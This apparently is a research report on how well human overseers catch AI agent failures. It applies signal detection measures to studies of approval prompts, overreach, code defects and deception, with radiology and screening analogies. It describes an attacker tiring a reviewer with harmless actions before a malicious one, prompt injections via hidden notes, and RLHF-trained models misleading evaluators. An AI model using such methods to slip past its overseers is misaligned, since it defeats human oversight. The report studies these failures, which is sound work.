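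The researchers then drew seven judgments at random for each image and took the majority answer. This reduced misses at almost every base rate, but at 10% it increased them. The reason is easiest to see with three people who each have the same chance p of being right and whose errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, which has a probability of p³, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

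chance that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is larger than p when p is above one half and smaller when p is below it. At a 10% base rate, p was 0.489 for blasts, so the formula gives 0.483 for three people, and the equivalent calculation for seven gives 0.476.

The loss is small here because p is close to one half, but real cases differ in difficulty. If an overseer working alone has a 70% chance of catching a failure, a majority of seven has an 87% chance. At 30%, the majority's chance falls to 13%. Majority voting therefore works worst on subtle failures, where a company most needs extra opinions.

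A company could have several people review each case and flag it if any of them does. Three people who each catch 48.9% of blast cells, judging independently, would together catch 87%. But if each also flagged 5% of the harmless cells, together they would flag 14% of them.

### A second reader

Several countries have two radiologists read every mammogram, often with a third to settle disagreements. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips (2021), in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, tested double reading by having people with no medical training search mammograms for rare masses. Pairs missed substantially fewer masses than people working alone. Pairs in the same room were better than individuals at telling mammograms with masses from those without, while pairs in separate rooms missed fewer because they had a looser threshold for reporting a mass.

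Clinical results are mixed, but some are encouraging. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports that double reading found 148 cancers among 28,636 women, compared with 137 for single reading. This raised the hit rate from 87.8% to 94.8%, while about 40 more healthy women had a false alarm. That is roughly four false alarms per extra cancer found, far fewer than a looser threshold would usually produce at such a low base rate. Double reading required a second reading of every mammogram and a discussion of the 5.6% on which the readers disagreed.

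How much a second reader helps depends on whether the two readers miss the same failures. If each misses 30% of failures independently, both miss 9%. If each still misses 30%, but 15% of failures look innocent to everyone and the rest of each reader's misses are random, both miss about 18%.

In experiments with letters, Wolfe (2024) found that most errors were random, which supports adding a second reader. *Errors in visual search* reports that errors are mostly random for clearly visible targets, but that people miss faint targets more consistently. A second person reading an agent's log would probably catch a dangerous command that the first skimmed past, but may be little help if a harmful command looks routine in the log.

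### Feedback and probability ratings

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. Two-thirds of the images were unlabeled, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third had known answers, so users received feedback on those images, and their scores on them decided who won prizes.

The researchers varied the proportion of blasts among the feedback images (20% or 50%) and how users answered (yes or no, or a probability given with a slider). Each user took part in only one of the four combinations.

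When blasts made up 20% of the images with feedback, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts among the unlabeled images and flagged 10% to 15% of the harmless cells. When blasts made up 50%, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, even though the unlabeled images were the same. The share of positives in feedback can thus shift people's threshold for flagging unlabeled cases. Epping and colleagues recommend training people on a set of known cases with extra positives and measuring their performance on a separate set with the real base rate.

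Probability ratings helped individuals little, but they reduced misses when the researchers combined nine people's answers. When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, the majority of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts, while the average of nine probability ratings missed far fewer. A person who thinks an image is 45% likely to show a blast and one who thinks it is 5% likely would both vote no, but averaging their ratings preserves the difference.

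The researchers then recalibrated the ratings, which means adjusting them to match how often images with such ratings really showed blasts. If p is the original probability and f the adjusted one,

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

A higher β raises every probability, and an α above 1 makes the ratings more extreme. For example, when α and β are both 2, a rating of 30% becomes 58% and a rating of 10% becomes 8%. The researchers estimated α and β from the images with known answers.

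Recalibrating each person's ratings separately backfired. In the group with 20% blasts in the feedback, individuals' miss rate rose to about 60%, while their false-alarm rate fell to about 3%. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person had rated too few known images for a stable correction. The cut-off probably contributed too, because the researchers counted an image as a blast only if its probability exceeded 50%. When only one image in five is a blast, modest evidence seldom raises the probability that high, so a well-calibrated person will miss many blasts, just as the overseer who maximized plain accuracy missed nearly every misaligned case.

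Averaging nine of these corrected ratings still missed about 55% of blasts. When the researchers also recalibrated the averages, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

The second correction worked because the averages were much too low. Among images with an average rating between 29% and 43%, about 75% were blasts. This can happen when people have independent evidence. Suppose three such people each give a probability of 40% when the base rate is 20%. Each person's evidence raises the odds from 1/4 to 2/3, a factor of 8/3. Combining all three gives odds of 1/4 × (8/3)³, or 4.7, which is a probability of 83%, while the average of their ratings is still 40%.

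As long as α is positive, recalibrating the averages keeps the images in the same order, so it changes only the threshold and not the AUC. Lowering the cut-off for the uncorrected averages would have had the same effect. The improvement in discriminability came from pooling nine opinions. The published rates imply a d′ of about 1.5 for individuals and 3.2 for the recalibrated group.

Few companies could afford nine opinions on every command, but they might be able to afford them for the cases they use to test or train an AI overseer. Errors in those labels can carry over to the overseer. Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on each set of labels. The yes-or-no votes had missed 28% of blasts, and the classifiers trained on them missed 24%. Recalibration also needs enough known failures to estimate α and β. The researchers had 116 known blasts and a base rate of 20%, and both would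 be hard to match with real misaligned actions.

### Planting extra targets

Airports in many countries use Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners when they have found one. Airports use it mainly to train and monitor screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find the real ones.

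In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In another block, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. Some students saw these at random points, all containing a T, while the others saw them together in the middle, with a T in half of them. Both methods raised the hit rate on the original displays by a similar amount.

Later experiments used two targets, a T and an O. Planted targets raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another. False alarms were very rare and did not change significantly.

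The benefit depended on which target the researchers planted. When all the planted targets were Ts, students found more of the real Ts but no more of the Os. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked first at items that resembled the target they saw most often in planted displays. They didn't examine more items before giving up. The share of targets they missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at and still missed did not change significantly.

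Becker and colleagues infer from the stable false-alarm rate that discriminability improved, though false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d′. The eye movements support their conclusion, but the false-alarm rate is weak evidence for it. Under the equal-spread model, a looser threshold that raised hits from 68.7% to 74.4% would raise false alarms only from 1% to about 1.5%, an increase the experiments could easily have missed.

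An earlier study, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), was less favorable. It tested whether a screening service should use its readers' time for a second reading or for planted targets. In the double-screening condition, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements, and 4% of the images contained a target. In the other condition, one person searched each image, and the time saved went to extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%. Participants knew about the extra images and received feedback on them.

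When the target was a T on a noisy background, planted targets probably raised both hits and false alarms, and there was weak evidence of a higher d′. In a second experiment, the target was a blurred disk that resembled a tumor and was easy to confuse with the background. Hits probably rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ was about the same as with double screening. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

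The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Becker and colleagues compared planted targets with one person searching alone, while Chen and Howe compared them with two readers, which is harder to beat. Chen and Howe's groups also followed different procedures for reviewing flagged images, so the planted targets were not the only difference between them. Their estimates are also imprecise because they had only seven pairs of initial readers.

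The kind of target probably also matters, because a looser threshold causes more false alarms when more harmless items resemble the target. The amount of planting is an unlikely explanation, because planted displays raised the base rate to 40% in Becker and colleagues' later experiments, close to the 44% in Chen and Howe's.

On this reasoning, planted failures would be most useful to overseers looking for unmistakable acts, such as wiping a production database. Overseers judging whether an agent slightly exceeded its instructions would probably raise many more false alarms. The planted cases should also cover many kinds of failure. Chen and Howe describe a luggage experiment in which showing a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Similarly, practice at spotting deleted files may not help an overseer notice a data leak.

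Planting failures on this scale takes a lot of work. If real failures are very rare, raising the base rate to 25% takes one planted failure for every three real cases. Planting fewer may help less. When only 10 of 200 displays contained a planted example of one target, Becker and colleagues found a small benefit for that target with feedback and none without it. A company that already plants failures to measure its overseers should therefore tell them promptly which ones they missed.

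### Rewards, warnings and delays

Another approach, suggested by the formula for the best threshold, is to make overseers lose more when they miss a failure. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) asked people to look for three household objects. Half of the displays contained one of the three. The most common object appeared in 70% of those displays and the rarest in 10%. In one experiment, a quick correct answer earned 1 point for the most common object and 7 for the rarest, so both offered the same expected reward. In another, it earned 2 points for any object. The points were entries in a £25 lottery.

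People missed the rarest object most often in both experiments, but the gap was smaller when that object earned more points. The comparison is exploratory because different people took part in each experiment, and only one of the two statistical tests for misses was significant. The analysis also didn't compare false alarms, so it can't show whether people became better at finding rare objects or just more willing to say one was there. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a stronger scheme, with larger penalties for misses than for false alarms, restored detection of rare targets, but those experiments used a single, simple target.

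A company could offer overseers bonuses for catching failures it has planted, since it knows which cases those are. Paying for every flag would also reward false alarms.

Warning people about misses can also loosen their threshold for flagging a case. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, researchers falsely told one group searching mammograms that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. This group missed fewer cancers than people who received no feedback, but raised more false alarms, and d′ did not change significantly. Another group received false feedback about both kinds of error, and its misses didn't fall but its false alarms still rose. Lying to professional overseers would damage their trust in later feedback, so true results from seeded cases would be better.

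Milder forms of encouragement had mixed effects. Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced misses in a letter search but not in a mammogram search. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce misses in mammograms.

Making people slow down has worked poorly. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes an experiment that gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. They took longer but were no more accurate, perhaps because they had already made up their minds and were just waiting. A timer that disables the approval button for a few seconds could fail for the same reason.

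Peltier and Becker tried showing people which parts of an image they had already searched. In the first experiment, people looked for the cartoon character Waldo in crowded scenes, and an eye tracker uncovered each part of the picture as they looked at it. The hit rate rose from 65% to 76%. When the display instead grayed out the parts people had already viewed, the hit rate fell from 66% to 53%, apparently because the graying discouraged them from looking twice. Two versions with letters made no significant difference. Graying out the parts of a log that an overseer has already opened might also discourage a useful second look.

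Changing the question removed the prevalence effect in an experiment described by Becker and colleagues, in which people picked the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present. But people had to pick something in every display, and the effect returned when later researchers added a yes-or-no decision about the chosen item. Asking overseers to name the riskiest step in a session may therefore help them look in the right place without helping them decide whether to flag it.

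### Sending people fewer cases

A company can also change which cases reach its overseers, rather than changing the overseers' habits. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines this for coding agents. An AI scores the risk of each action, and the system escalates actions above a chosen score to a human reviewer. Escalating more actions means fewer dangerous ones are approved automatically, but it also tires the reviewer, who may start approving everything.

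Turan models this with a simulated reviewer and tests no people. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20%:

hit rate after n reviews = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)]

Turan applied the model to 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to classify. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through.

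| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share to escalate | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation also suggests that an attacker could defeat such a system by tiring the reviewer with harmless actions. With C at 25, the attacker submits 50 harmless actions and then a malicious one. If the system escalates 88% of harmless actions, the tired reviewer approves the malicious one 40% of the time. If it escalates 26%, the reviewer is not yet tired and catches it. At that lower rate, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer begins to tire.

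Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers, whereas real people make mistakes when fresh and can take breaks. Evidence from radiology suggests a gentler decline. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips describe a clinical trial in which one group's second readers read the mammograms in reverse order, so that the two readers would not be tired for the same images. Individual radiologists recalled fewer women as they worked, but reversing the order did not change the number of cancers found. People clicking through approval prompts may tire faster than radiologists, but nobody has fitted Turan's curve to them.

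The model also leaves out a possible advantage of selective escalation. It raises the base rate of misalignment among the cases people see, the reverse of Sawyer and Hancock's prevalence paradox. Suppose a person at a company reviews only the actions that Claude Code's AI overseer flags. If one action in 1,000 is misaligned, the overseer's published error rates imply that about one in six flagged actions would be misaligned.

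The filter would also approve 17% of the misaligned actions without human review. If a person reviewing everything would catch half of the misaligned actions, that person would have to catch at least 60% of those the filter flags to keep the overall catch rate from falling. The higher base rate and lighter workload might well produce that improvement, but only an experiment with real overseers could confirm it.

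## What studies of people overseeing AI have measured

Researchers have recently begun to count how many failures people catch when they oversee AI, though few of their studies meet the standards of reader studies in radiology. The studies have used three kinds of failure, which test different abilities, so the hit rate for one kind is weak evidence of the hit rate for the others. An overseer can often recognize a dangerous or unauthorized act from the command itself. Finding an error requires working out the right answer, and detecting deception requires judging whether the AI believes what it says.

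### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for the approval experiment mentioned at the start, which it published in August 2026. The testers coded in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt. Approving it ran nothing harmful.

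Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Claude Code's AI overseer judged the same commands and blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers and the overseer both rejected 137 commands, and testers refused 6 that the overseer allowed.

| | AI overseer blocked | AI overseer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
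| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Chance can't explain a split of 800 to 6. The table also shows that these testers would have added little as second readers. They refused 15% of the commands that the AI overseer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the AI overseer alone.

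The experiment had far more testers than any radiology study has readers, but each tester judged only one dangerous command. The data therefore can't show whether about one tester in seven read every prompt or every tester read about one prompt in seven. A company could screen for careful people only in the first case. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. The 95% interval for the testers' hit rate, about 12% to 16%, accounts only for variation among testers. If there were just a few commands, adding more testers would not make the result apply to other commands.

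The stakes were also unrealistic. The testers would have lost nothing if a directory had been deleted, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. It chose the commands and has not published them. The AI overseer is meant to block irreversible and destructive actions, so a set of blatant examples would favor it. In the stress test described earlier, which used different cases, the same product failed to block 81% of misaligned actions.

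Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI overseer's block rate stayed flat. Laboratory research on vigilance and habit predicts such a fall. But the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been different from the start, since people who approve quickly get through more prompts. Giving each tester one dangerous command early and another late would separate the two explanations. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a slower decline also occurs, as people who delegate their work lose the skills they need to check it. Their position paper has no detection data, and a single-session experiment can't test the idea.

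### The missing false-alarm rate

Anthropic's most serious omission is the testers' false-alarm rate. Without it, readers can't tell whether the hit rate was 13.6% because testers couldn't recognize danger or because they could but almost never refused anything.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the testers refused 3% of ordinary commands, which is the share of all prompts that Claude Code's users refuse. Then

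d′ = z(13.6%) − z(3%) = −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78

and c is 1.49. Such an overseer would have an AUC of about 0.71 and a very strict threshold. Small changes in the assumption alter the picture completely.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 1.19 |

The middle row is unreliable because its 3% comes from different people, who were working on their own projects and judging different commands. Some of the commands they refused may have been dangerous, and they may have refused others because they wanted the work done differently. The testers had less reason to object to a harmless command, so their false-alarm rate might have been well under 3%.

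Anthropic could probably settle this by publishing how often the same testers refused ordinary prompts in the same sessions. A stronger design would show half the testers an alarming-looking command that the task clearly permits. If they refused it almost as often as the dangerous command, the refusals would reflect general nervousness about alarming words.

### Approval in everyday use

The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's real users is higher than an earlier figure of 93% quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. If the two figures are comparable, the share of prompts that people refuse has more than halved. Claude may now propose fewer unwise commands, or people may be reading less. The practitioners' own accounts suggest that they often read only part of a request: 32% said they check which file it names, and 25% said they concentrate on the command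 or title.

Many commands run without a person seeing them. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. If a quarter of dangerous commands arise in such sessions, a person who catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands they see would catch about 10% of all dangerous commands.

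Even when a prompt appears, it may not contain the information an overseer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever code the script contains. If the script is harmful, a user who approves it has missed a failure, but a more attentive user would probably have missed it too when reading the same prompt.

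Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged between May and June 2026. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those approved manually contained an unrequested action at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because people probably use the two modes for different work and the percentages depend on which sessions the monitoring flags in each mode. Neither percentage is a miss rate, since both are shares of flagged sessions.

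### Unauthorized acts with false alarms counted

Two smaller studies measured both kinds of error. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without software backgrounds to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other 7 went beyond the tasks, for example by reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

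The 34 participants stopped 142 of 238 unauthorized actions, a hit rate of 60%, and refused 6% of the required actions. Thirty of them let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for the call. Without that action, the hit rate would be 68%.

Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task did not call for it. This rule is clear, but a user might be glad of the airport call to confirm the flight, so some of the recorded misses may be reasonable decisions to accept help. Publicly posting the user's travel plans fits the label better, and 79% of participants refused it. With only seven unauthorized actions, the hit rate depends more on which actions were chosen than on how many people took part. If the seven are treated as a random sample of possible overreach, the 95% interval for the hit rate is roughly 40% to 80%.

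In Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues' *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the unsafe requests were harder to recognize. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request is unsafe only because of what happened several steps earlier.

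Twenty volunteers judged such requests using a conventional approval prompt, which briefly described the action. Each saw six unsafe requests and six safe ones. They refused 54 of the 120 unsafe requests, a hit rate of 45%, and 8% of the safe ones. But the prompt did not show the exact details of the action, the user's original restriction or the earlier steps. In about two-thirds of the unsafe cases, recognizing the violation required relating the request to those earlier steps. The 45% therefore depends on the prompt as well as the people, and should not be read as the limit of what careful people can detect.

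### Errors in code

An overseer can often check work for errors by running it, but a passed test can be falsely reassuring. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each build six short Python functions with a coding agent. The researchers made the agent's first version correct in two tasks, visibly broken in two, and silently defective in two, meaning that it contained an error the automatic checks did not catch. The programmers' instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

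Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). This figure slightly understates detection, because in four cases a participant recognized the defect but failed to repair it. The researchers used prompts, code runs and edits to trace where each of the 43 failures occurred.

| What happened | Silent defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| No checking beyond the automatic checks | 6 |
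| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Targeted checks, but of the wrong risk | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect appeared, but the participant misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognized the defect but didn't repair it | 4 |

Most of the failures seem to have occurred because the overseer never checked the part of the agent's work that contained the problem. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a canceled charge could reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero.

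Nine of the 12 people who received the billing defect fixed it, but only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The study has only six silent defects, so its overall rate depends as much on the choice of cases as Yan's does. The same rough calculation gives an interval of about 15% to 65%. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

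A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. When a silent defect immediately followed a visibly broken task, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. A test that treated each person's results as a unit gave a p-value of 0.046, and the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, a planted failure would keep an overseer alert only until the next few successes.

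Participants also improved from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but more of those checks addressed the real defect. One participant said that the results had made them suspect a trap. The improvement could reflect better-targeted checks, a lower threshold for suspicion, or both. Telling these apart requires a false-alarm rate, which the study doesn't report. The researchers could calculate one from the study's 72 tasks with correct code by counting how often participants "repaired" code that was already right.

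*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) did measure false alarms. In the study, 86 Python programmers each judged ten AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state a condition the program's result must satisfy. About half of the assertions were logically wrong. The programmers recognized 49% of the wrong ones and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones. The labels are strong because an assertion counts as wrong if it fails for at least one valid result. The study also used 52 different assertions, a better sample of cases than in the other studies. But the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models may make rarer or subtler mistakes.

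Kaufman and colleagues emphasize that people were better at recognizing correct assertions (74%) than incorrect ones (49%). In signal detection terms, this gap reflects the programmers' threshold, which favored accepting assertions. The threshold also varied greatly between items. For one function, 10% of programmers rejected the wrong assertion and 8% rejected the correct one. For another, 82% rejected each. These percentages come from small samples, but the verdicts did not help distinguish the right assertion from the wrong one in either case.

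The table puts the studies side by side, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

| Failure to detect | Overseers | Share of cases with a failure | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command | 1,053 | one per session | 14% | not published | – | – |
| Overreach by an assistant | 34 | 39% | 60% | 6% | 1.8 | 0.66 |
| Unsafe request | 20 | 50% | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.75 |
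| Silent defect in code | 36 | 33% | 39% | not published | – | – |
| Incorrect assertion | 86 | 50% | 49% | 26% | 0.6 | 0.33 |

The d′ for overreach is three times the d′ for logical errors, but that may be because the cases differ in difficulty. Nobody has given the same overseers matched sets of both. The c column is more informative. Every measured threshold is above zero, so people leaned towards approval even when a third to a half of the cases were failures. They would probably flag even less readily if failures were rarer. If c rose by another 0.5, about as much as it did for Evans and colleagues' radiologists, the three hit rates would fall from 60%, 45% and 49% to 40%, 27% and 30%. The low base rate in Anthropic's experiment may therefore explain part of the gap between its 14% and the higher figures.

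### What flat confidence does to an ROC curve

People in both programming studies were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants rated how sure they were that their final code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for code with the defect fixed and 4.12 for code that still contained it. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, programmers' average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct and whether they had judged it correctly.

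This matters because an ROC curve needs ratings that rank the cases. Suppose an overseer flags 40% of defective programs and 5% of sound ones, and gives the programs that pass a confidence rating unrelated to their quality. The decisions to flag or pass give one useful point on the curve. Rechecking the passed programs with the lowest confidence would be no better than rechecking passed programs at random. Rechecking half of them would raise the hit rate to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 52.5%. The rest of the curve is therefore a straight line from the useful point to the top right corner.

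With only one useful point, the area has a simple formula:

AUC = (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2

For this overseer it gives 0.68. Fitting the usual smooth curve through the same point would give 0.84, because the fit assumes the overseer could have ranked the remaining programs quite well. Researchers who find flat confidence should therefore not fit a curve.

Asking people how thoroughly they checked the AI's work may produce more useful ratings. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study rated the thoroughness of their checking at 4.14 on average when they fixed a silent defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves as more thorough on the one they fixed, and only one as less thorough. The ratings were much more informative when compared with the same person's other ratings than with other people's. Participants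 also spent longer on defects they fixed (10.8 minutes) than on the rest (5.8 minutes), although repairing a defect itself takes time. Programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study had nothing to repair, and they still spent longer on the wrong assertions they caught (123 seconds) than on those they accepted (97 seconds).

A company could use this to choose which approved work to review again. Approvals that were unusually quick for that reviewer look like better candidates than approvals with low stated confidence.

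### Deception

Most evidence about deception is indirect. People are bad at recognizing written lies even when the liars are human. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) cites two meta-analyses by Hartwig and Bond, which found that people perform at chance when they judge directly how deceptive a statement is. It also describes research from 2023 in which direct judgments were 50% to 52% accurate. Accuracy rose to between 65% and 70% when people judged only how detailed each statement was. With a neutral threshold and equal numbers of true and false statements, 52% corresponds to a d′ of 0.1, and 65% to 70% to a d′ of about 0.8 to 1.0.

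Judging honesty by the amount of detail may not work on AI. It relies on people giving less detail when they invent a story, while a language model can produce invented detail as easily as true detail. But someone overseeing an agent often has evidence that these readers lacked. If the agent reports that all tests passed, the overseer may see from the log that it never ran them. Checking a report against a log is more like looking for an error than judging honesty, and people may well be better at it.

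Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested how people respond when an outsider has compromised the agent they are using. The 303 participants worked on realistic tasks from nine scenarios, and the tasks did not prompt them to expect a security test. In one scenario, a hidden note in a résumé led a hiring assistant to favor a candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, though 75.3% felt confident they could perceive risks from AI. Technical experts were often more susceptible, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content.

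Hit rates this low are alarming, but they don't measure how often the same people would suspect an honest agent. The deception also came from the attacker rather than the AI, so the study tests whether people notice false or manipulated output from an agent, which is important for security, but not whether they can recognize an AI that has its own reason to mislead them.

An older experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), tested whether ordinary training can make a model's mistakes more persuasive. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people would rate highly, usually as predicted by an automatic score. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each answer to a question about a long story. Ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run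 their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. Wen and colleagues call approval of a wrong output a false positive, which is a miss in this report's terms.

| Task | Miss rate before RLHF | Miss rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
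| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly improved the models' accuracy. The comparison used only problems that both versions got wrong, so the later version's wrong outputs were harder to catch. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors after the models were trained, so the result didn't come from a few gullible evaluators. People didn't try less hard either, since those checking programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. In the first row's setting, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all outputs, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing. The trained models invented convincing quotations and statistics for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write.

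The models' errors were persuasive, but the experiment did not establish that the models believed anything different from what they wrote. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, also weakens the experiment's explanation of where the errors came from. It found that in the story task the training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text. The model that assigned rewards was given none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the limited information as a deliberate choice meant to reflect realistic human evaluation.

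When Chandna and colleagues used the full stories, a newer model and several smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards while its answers got worse. They then kept the newer model but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of rising rewards and worsening answers still didn't return, so the missing text wasn't its only cause. They repeated one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

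Their criticism applies much more to the claim that standard training produces misleading models than to the measurements of people. The evaluators approved many more wrong answers after a model had learned to argue for them, whatever training flaw taught it to. An overseer's hit rate can therefore fall by more than 20 percentage points on the same questions because the AI presents its mistakes more convincingly.

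## Testing whether review tools help overseers

Overseers might catch more failures with a tool that summarizes the agent's log, highlights risky steps or gives its own verdict. They might also miss failures that the tool doesn't flag or mention. Radiology researchers study the same problem with software that marks possible tumors on scans by having radiologists judge the same cases with and without the software.

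### Aided, unaided and alone

In the standard study, readers review images with and without the software's output. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* advises training readers on the software first, so that the results don't reflect people who are still learning it. Researchers also score the software alone. This requires no readers, so they can use many more cases and find where the software fails, for example with particular scanners or groups of patients.

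Studies can order the two conditions in different ways. In a sequential study, a reader records an answer, then sees the software's output and may change the answer. This takes only one session and shows which judgments the software changed. But it tests the software only as a second opinion, and people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up. In the other design, readers judge all the cases without the software, then judge them again with it in a separate session weeks later. This suits software that displays its marks from the start. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) lists when readers see the output among the factors that can affect the result, along with the number and appearance of the marks and whether readers know which abnormalities the software looks for.

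### How AUC can rise when accuracy doesn't clearly change

*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used separate sessions to test Vis-BUS, a program that marks lesions and scores them from −100 (definitely benign) to +100 (definitely malignant). Six radiologists read 258 scans, half of them showing cancer, and read them again with the program after a two-week break. Their AUC rose from 0.921 to 0.953 (p = 0.002). Their accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.9%, but this change was not significant (p = 0.061).

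Both results can be true because AUC comes from the radiologists' own scores on the −100 to +100 scale, while accuracy comes from their decisions whether to recall the patient, which depend on their thresholds. The next table shows two of the six, with c calculated from the published rates.

| | AUC | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1, unaided | 0.944 | 90.7% | 24.8% | −0.32 | 82.9% |
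| Radiologist 1, aided | 0.952 | 96.9% | 36.4% | −0.76 | 80.2% |
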